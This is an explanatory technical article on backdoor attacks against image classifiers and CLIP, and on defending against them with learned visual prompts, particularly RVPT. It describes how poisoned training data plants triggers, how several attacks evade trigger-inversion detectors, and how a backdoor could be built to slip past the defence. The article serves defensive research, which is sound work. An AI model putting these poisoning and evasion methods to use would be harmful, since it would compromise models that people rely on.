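# Robust visual prompts as a defence against backdoor attacks on image models

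## Backdoors, visual prompts and the defender's position

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone plants in the model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. For example, a street-sign classifier with a backdoor might label ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The *target class* is the label that the attacker wants triggered images to receive.

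A *visual prompt* is a small learned addition to an image, or to the vectors that a model computes from the image, that adapts the model without changing its weights. Researchers developed visual prompts to give an existing model a new task with little computation. Some have since used them for defence, training a prompt to stop the trigger from working while leaving the suspect model unchanged. Whether this can succeed depends a good deal on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what the defender has available to train the prompt.

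### How a backdoor gets into a model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) treated backdoors as a supply-chain problem. Training a large network is expensive, so people pay someone else to do it, or download trained weights and adapt them. A customer who pays for training sends a network design and some data, gets weights back, and checks their accuracy on held-out images. A backdoored network passes this check because none of those images contains the trigger.

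The supplier can produce such weights in any way it likes. Gu and colleagues allowed the attacker to add images to the training set, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights directly. They mainly used the first method, *data poisoning*, in which the attacker puts the trigger on some training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains as usual. The network then learns both the real task and the shortcut. Their sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The backdoor also survived when they retrained a classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained classifier still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

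An attacker can poison data without controlling the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can only add a few images. Adding about 50 images to a face recognition training set of some 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%. One of their triggers was a pair of reading glasses.

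Models that learn from the open web are even easier targets. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) cite earlier evidence in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that poisoning CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, may take orders of magnitude fewer examples than poisoning an ordinary classifier. For their own experiments, they fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 (0.3%) of which carried a trigger.

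### Six attacks that recur

Let f be the classifier, x an image with true label y, and B(x) the same image with the trigger added. A successful backdoor gives f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c, where c is the target class. The standard attacks differ mostly in B, the function that adds the trigger.

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, stamps a small fixed patch on the image.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a trigger picture t faintly into the image, as (1 − λ)x + λt with a small λ.
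- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly with a fixed, smooth warp.
- ISSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as faint noise, so that every image carries a different trigger.
- TrojVQA requires two keys at once, a patch in the image and a word in the accompanying question; it comes from Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, who used the name for their collection of 840 clean and backdoored models.
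- BadCLIP, from Liang and colleagues in 2024, optimises the trigger pattern against CLIP's own image and text embeddings. (An unrelated attack by Bai and colleagues, which plants its backdoor during prompt learning, has the same name.)

Some defences use *trigger inversion*, the search for an input change that acts like the unknown trigger. Li and colleagues argued that these defences look for one pattern that sends any image to the target class, and that no such pattern exists when each image has its own trigger, as in ISSBA.

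The name WaNet covers more than one attack. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained with the basic method learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp, which made them easy for Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion detector, to expose. They therefore added a "noise mode", which gives some training images a different, perturbed warp but keeps their correct labels, so that only the exact warp works as a trigger. Their warp used a 4 × 4 grid of control points at strength 0.5. Zhang and colleagues ran WaNet without the noise mode, using a 224 × 224 grid at strength 1. On a 224-pixel image that is one control point per pixel, which makes the warp closer to a jitter than to a smooth bend. Beating this version does not show that a defence would beat the published attack, which is harder for at least one detector to expose.

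### How CLIP classifies an image

Most published prompt defences concern CLIP, which, unlike an ordinary classifier, has an image encoder V and a text encoder T that produce vectors in a shared space. Training moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions.

To classify, a user writes a description t for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP compares the image with every description by cosine similarity, s = cos(V(x), T(t)), and turns the similarities into probabilities:

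p(class k | x) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here τ is a fixed temperature that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. CLIP predicts the class whose description is most similar to the image. Users can change the list of classes without further training by writing new descriptions, and this "open-set" ability is much of CLIP's appeal. A *text prompt*, as used here, replaces the hand-written words around the class name with learned vectors.

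To plant a backdoor in CLIP, an attacker poisons the training data by pairing images that contain the trigger with captions about the target class, such as bananas. The trigger then moves an image's vector towards that of the banana description, whatever else the image contains.

### Pixel prompts

A *pixel prompt* is a visual prompt made of pixels. The usual design comes from Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*. They resize every image to 224 × 224 and add one learned pattern v, the same for all images, in a border 30 pixels wide. Training looks for the v that maximises the probability of the correct label,

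max over v of P(y | x + v),

and the gradient updates change v alone. At test time the user adds the finished border to each new image and runs the model as before.

A border of width p on an image with C colour channels, height H and width W has 2Cp(H + W − 2p) values. For a 224 × 224 image with three channels and p = 30, that is 2 × 3 × 30 × 388 = 69,840 values. The border covers 23,280 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 46%.

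Making the prompt even larger does not help. Bahng and colleagues found that accuracy on satellite photographs began to fall beyond about 70,000 values. *Enhancing Visual Prompting through Expanded Transformation Space and Overfitting Mitigation* (Enomoto, 2025) compared the border with a prompt over the whole image, using CLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Training accuracy was almost the same (97.53% against 97.35%), but test accuracy fell from 93.65% to 89.52% because the larger prompt overfitted. Randomly altering the training images recovered about two of the lost percentage points.

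An ordinary classifier also needs a *label mapping*, a rule that decides which of its outputs stand for the classes of the new task. For example, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 outputs, while CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Bahng and colleagues assigned outputs arbitrarily, giving output 1 to class 1, output 2 to class 2 and so on, and left the rest unused. The choice matters a lot. In a toy task of telling dogs from cats, a prompted network scored 100% when "dog" took the output of a dog breed and 62.5% when they swapped the two classes. Later methods match classes to the outputs that the frozen model produces for them. CLIP needs no label mapping because it uses descriptions of the classes instead.

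### Token prompts

A *token prompt* is a set of extra learned vectors placed among the tokens inside a vision transformer. The model creates the tokens by cutting an image into squares and turning each square into a vector, then passes them through a stack of layers in which they exchange information.

The equations in *ExIQA* (2024), a paper on judging image quality with CLIP, cover the two usual placements. In the shallow form, K learned vectors join the image tokens once, at the input:

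[x, p₁, …, p_K]

In the deep form, each layer has its own K vectors. The layer processes them along with the rest of its input, and the model then discards their outputs and inserts the next layer's set. A deep prompt can therefore affect the image's representation at every layer, whereas a border is applied only once, before the first layer.

Zhang and colleagues used the deep form. Their model, CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image encoder, has 12 layers and tokens of width 768. They added 50 prompt tokens to each of the last nine layers, for a total of 50 × 768 × 9 = 345,600 learned values. That is about five times as many as in the 30-pixel border, but only 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. The prompts still add considerable computation. The encoder represents a 224-pixel image as 49 square patches, with one token for each patch and one for the class, so 50 prompt tokens double the number of tokens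 in every prompted layer.

### What pixel prompts cost in accuracy

A defence is no use if it ruins the model, so the first consideration is how accurate a prompted model is without an attack. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported 54.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a border prompt and an arbitrary label mapping, and 92.94% for prompted CLIP. Bahng and colleagues got 87.7% from the same kind of ResNet-50 by training a single linear layer on its internal features (a *linear probe*), and 94.1% by fine-tuning the whole network. CLIP scored 89.0% with class descriptions alone.

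These figures no longer reflect what prompting can do, though the simple recipe is still in use. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline and got 51.58% accuracy from a clean ResNet-50, with half the usual training images. Enomoto did better by letting the prompt also rotate, rescale and recolour the image, and by choosing the label mapping from the model's outputs. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) made the largest change in *You Only Reprogram Once*. To find out how much of the poor accuracy was due to the prompt, they left the prompt untrained and fitted a statistical classifier to all 1,000 outputs of the frozen network in one pass over the data.

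| Model | Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Border prompt, arbitrary mapping | 54.99% | Huang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Border prompt, mapping chosen from outputs | 64.09% | Enomoto |
| ResNet-50 | Border, geometry and colour, mapping chosen from outputs | 72.92% | Enomoto |
| ResNet-18 | Border prompt with a learned linear output layer | 72.1% | Li and colleagues |
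| ResNet-18 | No prompt training, all outputs used | 86.2% | Li and colleagues |
| CLIP | Border prompt | 92.94% | Huang and colleagues |
| CLIP | Border, geometry and colour | 96.27% | Enomoto |

Much of the accuracy lost on ordinary classifiers therefore comes from reading the outputs badly. Training the prompt for twenty more rounds did not improve on the 86.2%. The prompt does help on some tasks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a trained prompt with a learned output layer reached 82.1% with the same ResNet-18, against 72.3% for the one-pass method.

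A defender can draw only limited conclusions from these results. The low scores come from models doing a task they were not trained for. A defender who prompts a classifier on its original task needs no label mapping and should start with much better scores. All the models in the table were also clean, so the figures measure the performance lost by using a prompt, not the prompt's effect on a trigger.

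### Who may be hostile, and what the defender holds

The attacker may supply the data, the model or the prompt. A malicious data supplier, as in Chen and colleagues' work, contributes poisoned examples but never touches the model. A malicious model supplier, as in *BadNets*, delivers finished weights and may have produced them in any way. Yang and colleagues, for example, built weights whose backdoor appears only after the victim has trained a prompt. A malicious prompt supplier, as in Huang and colleagues' work, leaves the model clean and plants the backdoor in the prompt. A defensive prompt addresses the first two threats. The user's best protection against the third is to train the prompt themselves.

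The defender's resources also vary. Nguyen and Tran sort defences by whether they act during training, on the finished model before use, or on each input as it arrives. A defender who receives a finished model cannot use the first kind. Zhang and colleagues assume such a defender, who has the weights and a few trusted images from the task at hand, but no poisoned examples and none of the model's original training data. Most of their experiments use 16 images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet and about 600 for a set of 37 pet breeds. They have in mind users such as a hospital that adapts CLIP to a rare disease. It is reasonable to assume that such users lack CLIP's original training data, which are not public.

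Some defenders can only send images to a model through someone else's interface. They cannot use token prompts, which require inserting vectors into the model's layers, but they can still use a pixel prompt by adding a border to each image before sending it. Training that border normally requires gradients from inside the model, though Enomoto notes earlier methods that learn one from the model's outputs alone.

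### Three measures of success

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on images without a trigger. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. *Poisoned accuracy* is the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly.

Suppose the target class is "banana" and the test set has 200 photographs, none of which shows a banana. The backdoored model labels 124 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 62%. With the trigger added to all 200, it labels 170 as bananas and 20 correctly, and gives the other 10 another wrong label. Its ASR is therefore 85% and its poisoned accuracy 10%. With a defence in place, the model labels only 4 of the triggered images as bananas and 90 correctly, and gives the other 106 another wrong label. The ASR falls to 2%, but poisoned accuracy is only 45%, so the attacker can still cause errors without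 being able to choose the label.

A backdoored model can misclassify many triggered images even when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. When Zhang and colleagues put a linear probe on a CLIP model with a BadNets backdoor, the ASR on ImageNet was 3.05% and clean accuracy was 59.64%, but poisoned accuracy was only 28.02%. Poisoned accuracy should be compared with a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images, because a patch can disturb a model that has no backdoor. Clean CLIP scored 58.29% on those images, against 62.01% on ordinary images.

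The ASR depends partly on whether the test counts images that already belong to the target class. Huang and colleagues measured an ASR of 9.93% on CIFAR-10 for CLIP with a clean prompt, which had no backdoor. The target was "automobile", and a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are automobiles, so the test evidently counted them. Walmer and colleagues exclude such images. On a ten-class task, an ASR of 10% may therefore mean a complete defence if the test includes these images, but an incomplete one if it excludes them.

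### Why prompt a suspect model at all

Replacing a suspect CLIP model means collecting hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs and training a new model on them. The pairs would again come from the web, which may be where the original model's poisoned data came from.

Fine-tuning the whole model is more realistic, and Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The first continues CLIP's own training on clean image-caption pairs. A defender with a classification task seldom has captions and must use a general collection instead, which left the ASR at 92.50% in their test. The second adds an output layer and trains everything on class labels. This reduced the ASR to 10.09% with a clean accuracy of 60.71%, a respectable result, but it took far more labelled data and CLIP could no longer accept new classes. This option is worth serious consideration for a defender who has plenty of labels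 and a fixed list of classes.

Prompting also takes little time, memory and data. Zhang and colleagues compared their defence, which trains token prompts to move the model's features away from their backdoored values, with CleanCLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole model on clean pairs. CleanCLIP took 3 hours 53 minutes, 17.6 GB of graphics memory and 250,000 pairs. Training the prompts took 45 minutes, 3.4 GB and 16,000 images on ImageNet, and a little over two minutes on the pet breeds. One frozen model can also be used for several tasks, each with its own small prompt.

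Visual prompting saves computation by training only a few values and leaving the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor stays in the weights. Anyone who runs the model without the prompt is still exposed to it, and with the prompt, the defence works only to the extent that those learned values stop the trigger from working.

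## Why an ordinary learned prompt leaves the backdoor in place

A defender who trains an ordinary prompt p on clean, labelled images minimises the clean loss:

L_clean(p) = average of −log P(y | x, p) over clean images x with true labels y

What the defender needs is a low loss on triggered images:

L_trig(p) = average of −log P(y | B(x), p)

Nobody can compute L_trig without knowing the trigger function B, so ordinary training never uses it.

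An ordinary learned prompt can fail to disable the backdoor for two reasons. There may be no prompt of this kind that disables the backdoor and keeps the model accurate, in which case the defender needs a more flexible kind of prompt or has to change the weights. Or such a prompt may exist but training on clean images does not produce it, in which case the defender needs a different training signal. Three small calculations, with numbers invented for illustration, help to tell these cases apart.

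### A linear classifier

A simple classifier might label an image "banana" whenever the score s(x) = w·x + b is positive. Adding a trigger t to the image changes the score by w·t, and adding a pixel prompt v changes it by w·v, whatever the image shows. If real bananas score +2, everything else scores −2, and the trigger adds 5, a photograph of a dog with the trigger scores +3 and is labelled "banana".

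To correct this, the prompt must lower the score by more than 3. But it lowers every image's score by the same amount, and a drop of more than 2 makes the model misclassify real bananas, so no prompt can block the trigger without causing those errors.

In general, let bananas score g and other images −h, and let the trigger add τ. A prompt that shifts all scores by c stops the trigger and still recognises bananas only if τ − h + c < 0 and g + c > 0, which requires τ < g + h. The trigger starts to work once τ exceeds h, so a prompt could cancel a weak trigger, with τ between h and g + h, but an attacker can avoid this by making the trigger stronger.

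### A unit with a threshold

Neural networks are not linear, which gives the defender more options. Suppose one hidden unit detects the trigger. Its input z is 0 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, and its output is max(0, z − 1), so it outputs 0 on clean images and 2 on triggered ones. That output raises the banana score.

If the prompt adds a fixed amount c = −2.5 to z, the unit's input becomes −2.5 on clean images and 0.5 on triggered ones. Both are below the threshold of 1, so the unit is always off. The backdoor no longer works, and the model's predictions on clean images are unchanged.

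Training on clean images does not favour this prompt. The unit is off for every clean image at any c up to 1, so the clean loss is the same at c = 0 and c = −2.5, and its gradient with respect to c is zero at c = 0. If training starts with c above 1, the unit disturbs clean images and the gradient lowers c, but only to 1. Triggered images then give the unit an input of 4, so the backdoor is stronger than it was without a prompt.

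A single triggered image with its correct label would change this. The unit is on for that image, so the gradient lowers c until it reaches −2 and the unit switches off. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a real experiment along these lines. The defender reconstructs an approximate trigger, adds it to clean labelled images and trains a prompt to restore the right labels. A small number of steps brought the ASR below 10% for every attack tested and kept clean accuracy within 1% of its original value. This shows how much difference the training signal can make, but the experiment used a text prompt that varies with the image, so it does not show that a fixed visual prompt would do as well.

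In real networks, unlike in this example, many units are smooth, so the gradient is small instead of zero, and one prompt affects thousands of units at once. Training may therefore move c up or down as a side effect of improving something else. The example explains why clean training does not push towards a disabling prompt, but training could still reach one by chance.

### A trigger that attracts attention

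In a vision transformer, each token gathers information from the others through *attention*. The model computes a score, or *logit*, for each pair of tokens, and turns the logits into shares that add up to one:

share of token j = exp(logit_j) / Σ_k exp(logit_k)

The token then receives an average of the other tokens' contents, weighted by these shares. A layer contains several *attention heads*, each of which does this with its own weights.

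Suppose one of the 49 patches in CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder contains the trigger and has an attention logit of 6, while the other 48 have logits of 0. The trigger's share of the attention is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 48) ≈ 403 / 451, or 89%. Adding 50 prompt tokens with a logit of 5 each adds 50 × e⁵ ≈ 7,421 to the denominator and cuts the trigger's share to 5%.

The combined share of the 48 ordinary patches has also fallen, from 11% to 0.6%, so the trigger still receives 8.4 times as much attention as the rest of the image put together, as it did before. The prompt does even more damage on clean images. With all 49 patches at a logit of 0, the prompt tokens take 99.3% of the attention, and the head passes on almost no information about the image. If the head is useful, minimising the clean loss will move the prompt away from this solution.

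Some evidence suggests that real triggers behave this way. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention maps for clean and triggered inputs to robot-control models. The maps looked alike in the early layers, but in the deeper layers attention moved from the objects in the task to the trigger. Because the study did not test CLIP classifiers, it makes the example plausible but does not confirm it for CLIP.

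### What a prompt can change within one layer

The ratio stayed at 8.4 to 1 in this example, and the prompt would also leave it unchanged if we had started with other numbers. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved this for any attention head in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They studied *prefix-tuning*, which places learned vectors before the text at every layer of a language model. This corresponds to a deep token prompt in a vision transformer.

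Let a be the share of a token's attention that goes to a single prompt vector s, and let W be the head's fixed matrix for turning tokens into contents. Then:

new share of content token j = (1 − a) × old share

new output = a·Ws + (1 − a) × old output

The prompt adds a term to the denominator of every content token's attention share but does not change the numerator, so all content tokens lose attention in the same proportion. The output moves towards Ws, which is the same vector for every input, and the input affects only how far the output moves. With K prompt vectors, the added part is a mixture of K fixed vectors. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, even the proportions of the mixture hardly changed between inputs, so the extra vectors in longer prefixes added little flexibility.

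Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change the matrices that produce the logits. In the example above, it could lower the trigger's logit from 6 to 0 without changing the other patches' logits. The trigger's share would then be 1/49, or about 2%.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning*, wrote out the same formula for vision transformers. They considered the fixed content of prompt tokens a weakness, so they computed prompts from each image instead. With 1% of the training images for a dog-breed task, this raised accuracy from 3.6% to 60.1%. They did not test backdoors. A prompt that varies with the image could in principle respond to a trigger, but it still would not learn how from training on clean images.

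The formula applies only partly to pixel prompts, because a border changes the patches it covers and so can alter their logits and contents. In the first layer, it doesn't change the relative attention among the uncovered patches, which is one reason the distance between trigger and prompt can matter.

### What prompts are good at

To test the consequences, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning scored 0% because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

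Prefix-tuning did much better when the model already had the skill. A model trained on four tasks at once, with no indication of which one to perform, got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix of 12 vectors combined two known skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% accuracy on an unfamiliar task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

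A backdoored CLIP can already classify images correctly, so a defensive prompt does not have to teach it a new skill. But Petrov and colleagues also point out that prompting preserves the skills a model learned in pretraining. They count this as an advantage over fine-tuning, which can erase those skills. For a defender it is a disadvantage, because the response to the trigger is one of the things the model learned.

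### What depth adds

The restriction on relative attention holds only within a layer. A prompt in one layer changes that layer's outputs, which are the next layer's inputs, and so it can change the next layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output for token i without a prompt, μ = Ws the fixed vector that the prompt contributes, αᵢ the share of token i's attention that goes to the prompt, and H the second layer's fixed matrix for comparing tokens. Apart from a constant factor, the second layer's logit for tokens i and j is the sum of four terms:

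- αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ
- αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ
- αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ
- (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

Suppose α is the same for every token. The terms in μᵀHμ and tᵢᵀHμ then add the same amount to all of token i's logits, so they cancel when the model computes the shares. The term in tᵢᵀHtⱼ is the original logit, scaled down. The term in μᵀHtⱼ depends on the token receiving attention, so it can be lower for the trigger than for ordinary patches. If it is −6 for the trigger and 0 for the other patches, then, ignoring the scaling, the trigger's logit falls from 6 to 0 and its share from 89% to 2%.

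An early prompt can therefore change the next layer's attention in a way that it cannot change its own layer's. Whether this is possible in a particular model depends on the frozen weights. The trigger's token must differ from ordinary tokens in some direction to which H responds, and some prompt must produce a suitable μ. Deep prompts provide another opportunity at every layer, and the units between attention layers supply thresholds like the one in the earlier example. If triggers attract attention mainly in the deeper layers, as in the robot policies, a prompt could act in several earlier layers.

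Fine-tuning is still more flexible because it can change H, and therefore how pairs of tokens interact. Petrov and colleagues returned to the counting task with a four-layer model and compared a 12-vector prefix with LoRA, which fine-tunes weights through small low-rank updates, using the same number of trainable values for each. LoRA reached 92% and the prefix 0%. These were toy tasks, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

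### Theorems about the existence of a prompt

Other theorems concern what the best possible prompt could do. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up by Petrov and colleagues, proves that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function if the head has suitable weights. This is consistent with their earlier result because, with weights designed for the purpose, the prefix can hold the answers as a lookup table and the head never needs a new attention pattern.

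A defender has to work with the suspect model's weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a universality proof for a specially constructed transformer, but it also gives two examples that no prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer reproduce together. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues dropped the earlier paper's assumptions about the weights. They proved that for any one-layer transformer and any two inputs, the pairs of outputs that prompting can reach occupy little more than a hyperplane in the space of all possible pairs. For transformers of any depth, they proved that the number of input-output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

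Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights in a different way, by showing that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can almost surely approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right prompt. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' limit because the network outputs one number, not a whole set of vectors. But the prompt may need to be very long. For a function with bounded slope on data that vary in d independent directions, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of prompt tokens. If d is 20, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as many tokens.

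Hsu and Lai also calculate their prompt from n examples of the desired function's inputs and outputs, rather than finding it by gradient descent. A defender wants a function that gives triggered images their true labels, but has no examples of this to calculate the prompt from. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) similarly points out that the 2024 universality proof shows that a prompt exists, but not that training can find it.

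None of these theorems settles whether a disabling prompt exists for a particular backdoored CLIP. That takes an experiment.

### Ordinary prompt tuning against BadCLIP

Zhang and colleagues planted the BadCLIP backdoor in CLIP and compared several ways of training on clean data, using ImageNet as the test.

| Training on clean data | What changes | Data | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
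| None | Nothing | None | 99.83% | 61.33% |
| Linear probe | A new output layer | Labelled ImageNet images | 99.70% | 59.33% |
| Ordinary token prompts | 0.35 million prompt values | 16 labelled images per class | 98.14% | 64.32% |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | All of CLIP, 126 million values | Image-caption pairs from CC3M | 92.50% | 54.50% |
| Fine-tuning with labels | The image encoder and a new output layer | Many more labelled ImageNet images | 10.09% | 60.71% |

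The ordinary prompts raised clean accuracy, as they were trained to do, by three percentage points, but lowered the ASR by less than two. Zhang and colleagues give an explanation similar to the threshold example: clean images do not contain the trigger's features, so training on them cannot teach the prompt to suppress those features.

The same experiments show that a prompt could disable the backdoor, at least in this model, but training with the ordinary clean loss did not produce one. Zhang and colleagues kept the frozen model, the prompt design and the 16 images per class, but added a loss that pushes features away from their original values. The ASR dropped to 2.76%, and clean accuracy was 61.81%, about 2.5 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. In the threshold example both prompts have the same clean loss, whereas here it may be slightly lower for the prompt that leaves the backdoor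 working.

Ordinary prompts are sometimes more effective than this. Zhang and colleagues also attached a backdoored CLIP to LLaVA, a model that writes image captions. With ordinary prompts, the captions of triggered images mentioned the target class 81.21% of the time, down from 95.12%. In an image search test using captions of the target class, a triggered image appeared in the top ten results 22.67% of the time, down from 74.67%. The model still ranked triggered images much higher than a clean model did, on average 27% of the way down the list compared with 96%. Without the prompts, the average was 9%.

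### Why fine-tuning with labels did better

The number of trainable values cannot fully explain why the backdoor survives. Contrastive fine-tuning changed every weight in CLIP and still left most of the backdoor in place. It used the same kind of loss and the same source of captions as the training that planted the backdoor, but without the poisoned pairs. The model probably fitted such data well already, so fine-tuning changed the weights that carry the backdoor very little.

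Fine-tuning with labels gives the image encoder a new objective. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects an older attack, Blended, in a smaller CLIP they had trained. In a clean model, the embeddings of an image with and without the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. In the backdoored model, the similarity was 0.19, and triggered images of all classes formed a separate cluster. Fine-tuning the image encoder on clean labelled images raised the similarity to about 0.65 and broke up the cluster. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the encoder forgets the false association as it adapts to the new task.

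Training can make a model forget a backdoor without any triggered images, because improving the model at something else can overwrite the weights that carry the backdoor. Prompt tuning cannot work this way because it leaves the weights frozen. Even when the weights do change, forgetting is not guaranteed. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor and proves that, near the backdoored weights, the gradients of clean fine-tuning and of the backdoor point in the same direction, so clean training need not erase it.

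Fine-tuning with labels used more data and trained more weights than ordinary prompting did, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not separate the two effects. It would help to train ordinary prompts on as many labelled images as the full fine-tuning used, and to fine-tune the full model on only 16 images per class. If the account given here is right, ordinary prompts would leave most of the backdoor in place even if they were trained on all of ImageNet.

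### Why a linear probe stops some attacks but not BadCLIP

The linear probe had almost no effect on BadCLIP but looked like a good defence against older attacks. On ImageNet it cut the ASR from 98.52% to 5.52% for Blended, from 87.18% to 0.65% for WaNet and from 60.01% to 0.08% for ISSBA.

As with BadNets, accuracy on poisoned images stayed low. With the probe, the model correctly classified only 14.94% of images with the Blended trigger, compared with 54.16% for a clean CLIP, so the trigger still distorted the features.

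The way the attacks work may explain this. Ordinary poisoning ties the trigger to the banana caption, but the probe replaces captions with an output layer that learns where photographs of each class lie. An image can be close to the banana caption without being close to photographs of bananas. BadCLIP also targets image embeddings, so its triggered images probably do lie among the photographs of bananas. An output layer trained on clean features would then label them as bananas too. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to the trigger's alignment with image features. They found the same pattern in two larger CLIP encoders, where the probe left BadCLIP's ASR at 97.73% and 99.35%.

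Ordinary token prompts have a further disadvantage in CLIP, because the model still compares each image with the description that the attacker tied to the trigger. A defender could train a new output layer along with the prompts, as the original visual prompt tuning does. That might help against older attacks, but it seems unlikely to remove BadCLIP, which survived both the prompts and the new output layer when Zhang and colleagues tested them separately.

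## Prompts trained to move away from the backdoored model's features

Ordinary prompts left BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) at 98.14% because training on clean images does not teach the prompt to suppress the trigger. Zhang and colleagues looked for a substitute training signal that a defender could compute from clean images alone. They assumed that a trigger works through features the task does not need, so they trained the prompt to discard as many of those features as possible. They call the method Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT).

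### Perturbation resistivity

A classifier trained on ImageNet labels only has to learn what separates 1,000 classes, and can ignore everything else in the picture. CLIP learns from captions, which describe more than the class. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) gives colours and the relative positions of objects as examples. The method rests on Zhang and colleagues' argument that CLIP therefore encodes many details that do not help with a given classification task, including small disturbances to the image, and that a trigger can easily reshape its features as a result.

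They measure this with *perturbation resistivity*, the similarity between the features of an image and the features of the same image after a perturbation δ:

PR(x, δ) = sim(h(x), h(x + δ))

Here h(x) is the model's representation of the image at some layer, and sim is a similarity score such as the cosine. A value of 1 means the perturbation did not change the features' direction, while a low value means the model encoded the perturbation.

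In the slides for the paper, Zhang and colleagues plot resistivity layer by layer for four encoders: a CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the same model with ordinary prompts and with RVPT, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The perturbations include the trigger. They report that CLIP has low resistivity and that RVPT raises it.

### The two losses

RVPT keeps the clean loss from ordinary prompt tuning and adds a *feature-repelling loss*, which is high when the prompted model's features resemble the original model's:

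L(p) = L_clean(p) + α · L_repel(p)

L_repel(p) = average of sim(h_l(x, p), h_l(x)) over clean images x and deeper layers l

The weight α sets how much the second loss counts. One training step goes as follows.

1. The frozen encoder processes a batch of clean, labelled images without any prompts, and the defender records the features in the deeper layers.
2. The encoder processes the same images again with 50 prompt tokens in each of its last nine layers.
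3. The defender compares the final image embeddings with CLIP's embeddings of "a photo of a ..." for every class, which gives the clean loss.
4. The defender compares the two sets of features, which gives the repelling loss, and adds it to the clean loss with weight α.
5. The gradient of the sum updates the prompt tokens. CLIP's own weights stay as they were.

After training, the first pass is no longer necessary.

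The two losses can conflict. A prompt could move the features furthest from the backdoored model's by scrambling them, but the model would then misclassify clean images. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a prompt has a clean loss of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, and that a change would lower the similarity to 0.3 but raise the clean loss to 1.0. With α = 1, the change lowers the total from 1.7 to 1.3, so training makes it. With α = 0.1, the change would raise the total from 0.98 to 1.03, so training doesn't make it. Zhang and colleagues expect the compromise to keep the features that predict the class, because losing them would raise the clean loss, and to remove the others.

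### Two backdoors that the losses would miss

Neither loss refers to a trigger, and it is easy to construct cases where both are low and the backdoor still works.

The hidden unit with a threshold from the previous section outputs 0 on every clean image, with or without the prompt that disables it. The repelling loss uses only clean images, so, like the clean loss, it does not favour that prompt. If a prompt shifts the unit's input above 1, the unit outputs a nonzero value on clean images where it previously output 0. The repelling loss then favours raising the input further, which would make the backdoor stronger.

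So RVPT should work reliably only if the trigger acts at least partly through features that clean images also activate. Zhang and colleagues assume roughly this when they say that triggers exploit CLIP's tendency to encode unnecessary detail, but an attacker may be able to build a backdoor that violates the assumption.

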